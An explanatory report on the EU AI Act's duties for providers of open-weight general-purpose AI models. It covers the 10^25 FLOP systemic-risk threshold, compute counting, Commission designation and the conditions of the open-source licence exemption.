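# Evaluation and risk-assessment duties for open-weight frontier AI models under the EU AI Act

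## What does the AI Act ask of developers who release model weights?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles cover AI systems, which are finished products such as recruitment tools or chatbots. Chapter V covers the large, general-purpose AI models on which many of those products run. It places duties on the companies and other bodies that supply these models in the EU. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

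Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. The AI Act applies the same rules to both, except for one concession to open-source releases that does not cover the most advanced models. A developer who publishes a frontier model therefore has the same duties as a closed competitor, even though publishing it gives up much of the control that makes some of those duties feasible.

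### Weights and what a download allows

A modern AI model is a neural network, a series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers in those operations are the model's parameters, and large models have billions of them. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly to improve the outputs. When training ends, the weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone who has those files and a description of the network's structure (its architecture) can run the model without seeing the training data.

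Many developers offer a model only through an application programming interface (API), which sends customers' requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer can log requests, block an abusive account, or quickly replace the model.

Developers lose these controls once someone downloads the weights. People who hold the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see the questions or answers. They can also share copies, so deleting the original download page does not withdraw the model. And they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might do this so that the model handles clinical notes better. The same technique can remove a model's learned refusals to help with dangerous requests, usually for a tiny fraction of the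 original training cost.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever its licence. To count as open source under the Act, a model must also have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A model that anyone can download but whose licence allows only research use is open-weight but not open source.

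### Which models the rules cover, and who must comply

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers models released for download as well as those offered through an API. It sets no numerical threshold, but under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

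A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Engineers commonly estimate it as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10^23 FLOPs. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical of one-billion-parameter models with large training sets.

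The compute threshold can misclassify models in both directions, and the Commission allows for that. A model trained on a broad range of internet text using 10^24 FLOP is probably general-purpose, but a model trained with the same amount of compute that can only transcribe speech is not, because it performs one narrow task. A model below the threshold is still covered if it proves broadly capable.

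The Act defines general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to qualify if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models as equivalent. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to these capabilities and can spread at scale through products and services built on the model. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

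The duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current definition of a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies wherever the provider is based, even if the model is free.

"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts a model's first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download as an example. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. Where several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though the Commission wants each case assessed individually.

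Only the first supply of a model counts as placing it on the market. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a company that offers a model through an API in January and publishes its weights in June placed it on the market in January, not June. Publishing the weights would still matter a good deal for a systemic-risk model, because the Commission treats the provider's later work on a model as part of one continuous lifecycle. It expects risk assessment throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough work before key decisions, and it is hard to see publishing the weights as anything but a key decision.

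Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university group that posts a model outside any commercial activity may also fall outside Chapter V. Releasing the model for free is not enough to make the activity non-commercial, because the Act expressly provides that free supply can be commercial.

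### The duties, side by side

Article 53(1) sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 54 adds one for providers based outside the EU, and Article 55(1) adds four for systemic-risk models. An open-weight model can fall into any column of the table below. A model with a restrictive licence counts as an ordinary model, one with a qualifying licence is exempt from some of the duties, and a systemic-risk model gets no exemption, whatever its licence. The entries follow the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of the amended text, and the Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines.

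| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a): keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(b): give documentation to companies that build the model into AI systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(c): have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(d): publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
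| Article 54: appoint a representative in the EU | Yes, if based outside the EU | No | Yes, if based outside the EU |
| Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Article 55(1)(c): track, document and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Article 55(1)(d): secure the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

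The documentation for authorities describes the model's architecture, training process and data, compute, energy consumption and the results of the provider's own evaluations. The provider gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Separate documentation for product builders covers the model's intended tasks, its limitations and what builders need to integrate it.

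Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the open-source exemption. Drawing on the Act's preamble, the Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that a developer who publishes weights, architecture and usage information has already been fairly transparent. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because published weights reveal little about what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright. Developers must also still meet the general duty in Article 53(3) to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

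The open-source exemption removes some documentation duties and the need to appoint an EU representative, but it doesn't remove any safety duties. Chapter V imposes those only on providers of systemic-risk models, which Article 53(2) expressly excludes from the exemption.

A second open-source clause, Article 2(12), causes confusion. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. Because the exemption covers only systems, it does not remove the duties that Chapter V places on models. Article 53(2) would have no purpose if Article 2(12) already exempted open-source models.

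### The wording of Article 55(1)

The safety duties are all in Article 55(1). Under point (a), the provider must "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", in which testers try to make it misbehave or give dangerous help. The provision doesn't specify any particular test or pass mark. Because the state of the art changes, a method that was good enough in 2025 may not be good enough now.

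Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". These risks may arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Risks from use are harder for an open-weight developer to address, because most use happens on other people's machines. The provider must mitigate systemic risks but does not have to eliminate them. Article 55(1) does not forbid publishing weights or require official approval to do so.

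Point (c) requires the provider to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters.

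Point (d) requires the provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission says the purpose is to prevent theft, misuse or the widespread consequences of a malfunction. Because weights that are already public can't be stolen, this duty matters most for an open-weight developer before release, when a thief could obtain a model whose testing is unfinished.

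### Which texts bind

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is binding and applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The numbered recitals in its preamble help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Several points that matter to open-weight developers come from recitals, including the statement that direct download is a way of placing a model on the market.

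The Commission's guidelines rank below the Act and do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. For example, the 10^25 FLOP presumption is in Article 51 of the Act, so a provider who wants to escape it has to rebut it. The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the Commission and is not in the Act, so a court could disregard it.

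The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) is voluntary. It describes concrete measures providers can use to meet their duties under Articles 53(1) and 55(1). According to AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers with duties under Article 55. Other providers may choose to adopt that chapter's commitments.

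Providers that sign the Code must still meet all their duties under the Act. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request). Complying with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers, but adhering to a code does not. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Developers that would rather not design and defend their own compliance method therefore have a practical reason to sign.

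### Dates and the 2026 amendment

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them, including by fines, only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first amendment to the Act, took effect six days before the enforcement powers began. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 53, 54 and 55, or the dates on which they apply.

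The legislators replaced one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), which covers the assessment of codes of practice. Under the old version, the Commission could give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The new version removes that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states sit, and publishes the result. The legislators explained in the amendment's recitals that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. For open-weight developers, the change removes one way the Code might have gained wider legal force.

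A new prohibition elsewhere in the Act affects some open releases. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may place on the EU market an AI system intended to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Open-source systems are not exempt, because Article 2(12) keeps the Act's prohibitions in force for them. According to the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction after people have got around the safeguards depends partly on how the developer distributed the system. The prohibition applies to systems and adds nothing to the model duties in the table.

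The guidelines do not appear to have been revised since July 2025. The Commission's publication page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the text of 18 July 2025. The official online copy of Article 53, which includes the 2026 amendment, links to the guidelines with no mention of a newer version. The July 2025 text still describes the power to give a code general validity, which no longer exists, and the amended Act prevails on that point. The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines when practical experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them.

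## When is an open-weight model treated as a systemic risk?

The safety duties in Article 55 apply only to systemic-risk models, and publishing a model's weights does not determine whether it falls in that category. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

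The 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51(2) uses training compute as a stand-in for capability because nobody can test a model before it exists. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited by the European Commission.

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but it does not presume that a model below that threshold lacks them. Read literally, it classifies a model below the threshold as a systemic risk as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. In practice, the European Commission tells providers of models below the threshold that it does not expect them to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) predicted something like this before the Commission's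 guidelines came out, arguing that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests because it gives regulators a definite cutoff. A court could still apply the broader wording of Article 51, but for now most cases depend on how the developer counts its compute.

### What goes into the compute count

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which includes much more than the main training run. Its guidelines treat the common cases as follows.

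| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
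| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Recomputing intermediate values to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best 10. If a synthetic-data experiment fails and the developer discards all the results, that compute doesn't count, because the experiment informed the staff but contributed nothing to the model's training.

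The exclusion for distillation matters most for open-weight models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent". The student can gain much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. The developer must count the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, if those outputs are not public, but not the compute used to train the parent.

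Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A parent model with 200 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 2.2 × 10^24. If the developer kept only one generated sample in ten, the generation compute rises to 4 × 10^24 and the total to 5.8 × 10^24. Both totals are below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They exclude the compute used to train the parent, which may have been 10^26 FLOP.

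Reusing weights has the opposite effect. A developer that starts from existing weights must add the compute that trained them. A company that cuts down its own large model and trains it further therefore carries over the large model's whole count, while a company that trains a fresh small model on the large model's answers does not. (Where someone else modifies a published model, a separate one-third test decides whether they become a provider.)

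Caputo's main worry was reasoning models, which improve by working through a problem at length before they answer. He doubted that "cumulative" training compute could capture those gains unless regulators interpreted the phrase quite broadly. The later guidelines partly address this. Compute that updates the parameters counts, whatever skill it teaches, and compute used to generate non-public practice answers for training probably counts too. Compute that users need to run the finished model does not count. Each person who downloads an open-weight model decides how much of that compute to use, and the developer's estimate will never reflect it.

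### How developers estimate the total

Providers may choose their own method of estimating training compute, and the guidelines describe two. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a developer would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or just over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

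The architecture-based approach counts the operations directly. Both methods count every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, so training in an 8-bit format does not reduce the total.

The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because some inputs are uncertain, especially before training ends. The margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and still have met the accuracy requirement. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines contain no rule for deciding these cases, though providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties.

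### Two models on either side of the line

The Commission's annex gives the usual estimate, six operations per parameter per training token, for "dense" language models. These use all their parameters on every token, so the annex defines the parameter figure as the total. Many large open-weight models are instead "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Inactive parameters do no arithmetic. The annex's more general rule, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, therefore points to the active parameters:

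training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, show how much this matters. The designs in the last two rows of the table are invented.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all of them) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
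| Sparse design A | 50 billion | 32 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sparse design B | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Llama 3.1 405B's estimated training compute is nearly four times the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3's is a third of it. The presumption of systemic risk therefore applies only to Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 counts only its active parameters. Using total parameters would raise it to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Both models were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

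The same calculation also applies to the open-weight models of late 2026. A model with 37 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 45 trillion tokens. With 50 billion active parameters it takes 33 trillion tokens, and with 100 billion about 17 trillion. Total parameter count, which developers often advertise, doesn't determine whether a model reaches the threshold. A model with more than a trillion parameters can stay below it if only a few tens of billions are active per token.

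The token count also isn't enough to show whether a model close to the threshold crosses it. Design A is only 4 × 10^23 FLOP short, and reinforcement learning or a large batch of private synthetic data could easily make up the difference. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers seldom publish an itemised account of either.

Later training can also take a model over the threshold. The Commission counts a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so it expects providers to track total training compute throughout the model's life. A developer might publish weights at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, continue training, and cross the threshold with an update six months later. The duties would then begin when copies of the earlier version were already in circulation.

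### Does designation catch the models below the line?

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. It gained this power on 2 August 2025, a year before its power to impose fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes designation as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks but fall below the compute threshold, so a capable sparse or distilled model is an obvious candidate.

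Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts a copy of the annex that predates the 2026 amendment of the Act, and Articles 51 and 52 still refer to it. Most of its criteria concern the model itself:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a proxy such as cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output, with "biological sequences" as an example
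- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use

The remaining criteria concern a model's reach. The Commission must consider the number of registered end-users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market. Under the annex, that impact is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model.

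These measures of reach work well for a model behind an API, where every customer has an account, but poorly for downloadable weights. People who download weights from a public repository generally do not register with the developer, and they can pass the files on to others who never visit the repository. A model could therefore be running in 50,000 European companies without having any registered users.

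That means the 10,000-user presumption does not apply to a download-only release, but the European Commission can still designate the model. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria and mentions the number of business and end users without saying that they must be registered. The Commission could estimate reach from download counts, the number of modified versions or the cloud companies that host the model. Many open-weight developers also run their own API or chatbot, and users with accounts there do count. The Commission also does not have to show wide reach, since equivalent capabilities are enough. It has said that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which would help it designate an open-weight model that works well as an agent.

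Timing is the more serious weakness. After a designation under Article 52(4), the safety duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A provider below the compute threshold has no duty to announce its plans, so the Commission may first learn of a model on the day of release. It then has to gather evidence and give reasons for a designation. If the designation comes three months after launch, a closed provider can still restrict access while it carries out the risk assessment, but an open-weight provider would be assessing a model that thousands of people already have. Article 52(4) does not require the Commission to wait for a release, but to act earlier it would need good information from a source other than a notification.

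Designation therefore closes the gap in law, but only partly in practice. It can bring a strong model below the threshold under the duties that continue after release, and it warns the developer about its next model, but it is a poor way to ensure that a model is evaluated before its weights are released.

It's hard to tell how the Commission uses its power to designate models as posing systemic risk. Article 52 of the AI Act requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but no list appears to be public yet.

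### ESM3 and the general-purpose test

A model can be designated as posing systemic risk only if it is general-purpose. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this requirement leaves some potentially dangerous biological models entirely outside the safety duties.

ESM3 is a family of models from EvolutionaryScale that work with proteins instead of human language. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The three models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the larger two are available only through an API with safety filtering.

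Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step model of how an attacker might develop and release a biological weapon. They judged that access to ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from results, building and weaponisation. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation, not on laboratory tests, and they acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools add little real-world risk. The legal argument doesn't depend on who is right, because if the Act does not cover ESM3, its provider has no duty under Article 55 to find out how much risk the model adds.

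The Act does not specify whether a model limited to a single field, such as protein biology, can have "significant generality". One recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should count as general, and the 1.4-billion-parameter ESM3 seems to fit. The next recital gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples, and ESM3 does not look much like those. The Commission's guidelines considerably weaken the case for treating such a model as general. Their indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and they exclude models built specifically for "physical systems".

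The paper overstates the training compute of the smallest ESM3 at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The model's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens the paper reports imply only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version far better. The downloadable ESM3 therefore meets neither the compute nor the language criterion in the Commission's test. This strengthens the paper's conclusion that the model falls outside the rules, but it also makes the problem harder to remedy.

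In the short term, Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it. They would also have the Commission revise the guidelines, which it can do without new legislation. Annex XIII supports their reading because it mentions biological sequences, which would be odd if no biological model could ever qualify. Even so, the Commission would have to find that a small protein model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and EvolutionaryScale could challenge that finding in court. Amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose would provide a firmer legal basis but take much longer. The paper also suggests export controls and biosecurity law, which may suit a specialised tool better.

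### Notification can come before training

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the compute threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. Because developers reserve chips and plan their budgets well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins.

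For example, a developer that decides on 1 March to start a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in April must notify the Commission by 15 March, before training begins. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must monitor its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the estimate rises above the threshold.

In a short notification, the provider states the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. For an open-weight developer, the main effect is to alert the AI Office months before the weights are public, while the plan can still change. The Commission gets no such early warning about models below the compute threshold.

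Notification also sets a deadline for developers that have signed the Code. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, requires a signatory to have a confirmed safety framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. In the example above, the developer would need its framework by 12 April, whether or not it had decided to publish the weights.

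If the Commission discovers a model that its provider failed to notify, it can designate the model as a systemic risk under Article 52(1) and may fine the provider for that failure. In that case, the safety duties apply from the date the model met the condition for systemic risk, not from the date of the Commission's decision.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model should, exceptionally, not count as a systemic-risk model. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, despite its training compute. This argument becomes harder to make the further that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission also strongly advises the provider to disclose other details relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the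 number of training examples, how it curated the data and which tools it expects the model to use.

The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so a model that would have been at the frontier in 2024 might be well short of it in late 2026. A developer that trains an open-weight model today with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and gets middling results has a plausible case that its model is not among the most advanced.

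A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safety measures, whether in place or planned, as grounds for this argument. In its view, a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, though perhaps at an acceptable level, and the provider must keep assessing that risk. The provider can instead use the safeguards as evidence that it complies with Article 55.

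This makes particular sense for open-weight models. If a promise to train the model to refuse dangerous requests were enough, a developer could avoid the duty to test whether the model still refuses after someone downloads and fine-tunes it.

This rule is harder to apply when developers try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Filtering is a mitigation, but it also changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts relevant to capability. A developer could reasonably cite filtering as evidence of what its model lacks. That argument would be weak if the model still matched the most advanced models at programming, persuasion or autonomous work, because the comparison is of general capabilities, not one hazardous skill.

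Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft of the decision, hear it and give it access to the file. The duties still apply while the provider contests them, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. A provider that publishes weights while its case is pending must therefore already have met the pre-release duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

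A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment, but only six months or more after the decision and only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

In a statement published with the Code's final text in July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover more than just the most advanced models. They said they had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Measures designed for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then apply to much smaller developers, including some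 that release open weights.

The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, set up a fast and reliable procedure for contesting the presumption, explore criteria based on capability, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Article 51(3) already requires the Commission to adjust the threshold through delegated acts (secondary legislation that it adopts itself) when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lets it add benchmarks in the same way. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10^25 FLOP. Some of the preparatory work for a different approach exists in six reports by outside experts, published by the European Commission (2025) and coordinated by its Joint Research Centre, which cover compute thresholds and ways of categorising models.

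Raising the threshold alone would reduce the regulatory burden but widen the gap in coverage below it. At 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer face the presumption. Neither would a sparse model with 100 billion active parameters, unless its developer trained it on more than about 167 trillion tokens. Capability benchmarks could exclude dated models that used a lot of compute and catch efficient ones that used little. But relying on them would lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, that a developer can apply it before training starts.

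## Which models qualify for the open-source exemption?

The provider of an open-weight model without systemic risk must prepare full documentation under Article 53 unless the release meets three conditions. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must not make money from granting those rights. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. No authority grants the exemption in advance, so providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption will lack documents that the AI Office is entitled to request.

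The European Commission explained how it interprets these conditions in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026. This may be a mistake, but providers should check for a newer version before relying on the 2025 wording.

### AI systems have a separate exemption

The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 2(12), the exemption for open-source AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

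If a developer publishes a language model under an open-source licence, together with an open-source chat program that runs it, the model and the program are treated differently. The weights fall under Chapter V, so the developer's duties for them depend on Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The chat program is a system, so the relevant exemption is Article 2(12), which probably won't help. It does not cover systems subject to Article 50, whose transparency rules apply to systems that interact directly with people or generate text, images, audio or video. Most products built on a language model do at least one of these things. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception for systems "surprisingly limited", and *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, describes it as largely formal.

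The exemption also depends on timing, because Article 2(12) excludes high-risk systems only once they are on the market or in service. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, gives the example of an open-source emotion-recognition system that its provider tests in real-world conditions before placing it on the market. At that stage, the provider is exempt from the high-risk duties.

Article 25(4), a less familiar open-source clause, could affect model developers more. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The clause, which the European Parliament and Council reworded in 2026, exempts people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, it would require a developer whose model ends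 up in a recruitment tool to have a written agreement with the tool's maker, even if the developer has never heard of that company. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is still time to resolve this problem.

### What the licence must allow

A licence must grant all four rights to count as free and open-source under the Act. The European Commission interprets each right as follows.

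| Right | What the licence must allow | Conditions the Commission accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions | Reasonable safety and security measures, such as user verification, that do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin |
| Use | People can use the model without charge, and the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict them | Attribution, distribution on the same or comparable terms, and some safety restrictions |
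| Modification | Anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions | None listed |
| Distribution | Anyone who has the model can pass it on | Usually just crediting the authors and keeping their copyright notice |

The Commission also gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
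- a restriction that depends on the number of users, such as a duty to obtain another licence above a certain number of monthly active users
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A clause that binds only the world's five largest technology companies disqualifies a licence, as does a ban on all commercial use, because the size of the group affected makes no difference.

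Permissive open-source licences let people release modified versions on closed, proprietary terms, while "copyleft" licences require them to keep the original terms. One paragraph of the guidelines allows copyleft conditions, but another says recipients should be free to choose closed terms. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* reads the two together and concludes that both kinds of licence qualify. Recital 102, available online as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, supports this by expressly accepting licences that require "identical or comparable terms of distribution".

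A developer can verify the identity of users who download a model without losing the exemption. This has limited practical value, because the licence must let every verified user pass the weights on to people the developer has never checked.

### Can a licence forbid dangerous uses?

Under the guidelines, a licence can restrict some dangerous uses and still qualify. Paragraph 80 provides that a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. On its own, that would disqualify a licence that forbids people to build biological weapons with the model. But paragraph 84 permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory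 criteria that don't unfairly target particular users.

The drafting history helps explain the mismatch. In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* contained only the stricter rule. It allowed conditions on use solely to ensure credit and comparable distribution terms, and it did not mention user verification. The Commission added both safety allowances after the consultation but kept most of the old wording on use.

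Paragraph 84 therefore makes most sense as an exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect. The exception has weaker support in the Act itself. Recital 102 mentions only credit and comparable terms as acceptable conditions, and programmers have long understood "open source" to mean a licence that excludes no field of use. A court could adopt that meaning and disregard paragraph 84. However, Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows "usage", without adding "for any purpose". It would also be strange to impose extra paperwork on a developer because its licence bans weapons work.

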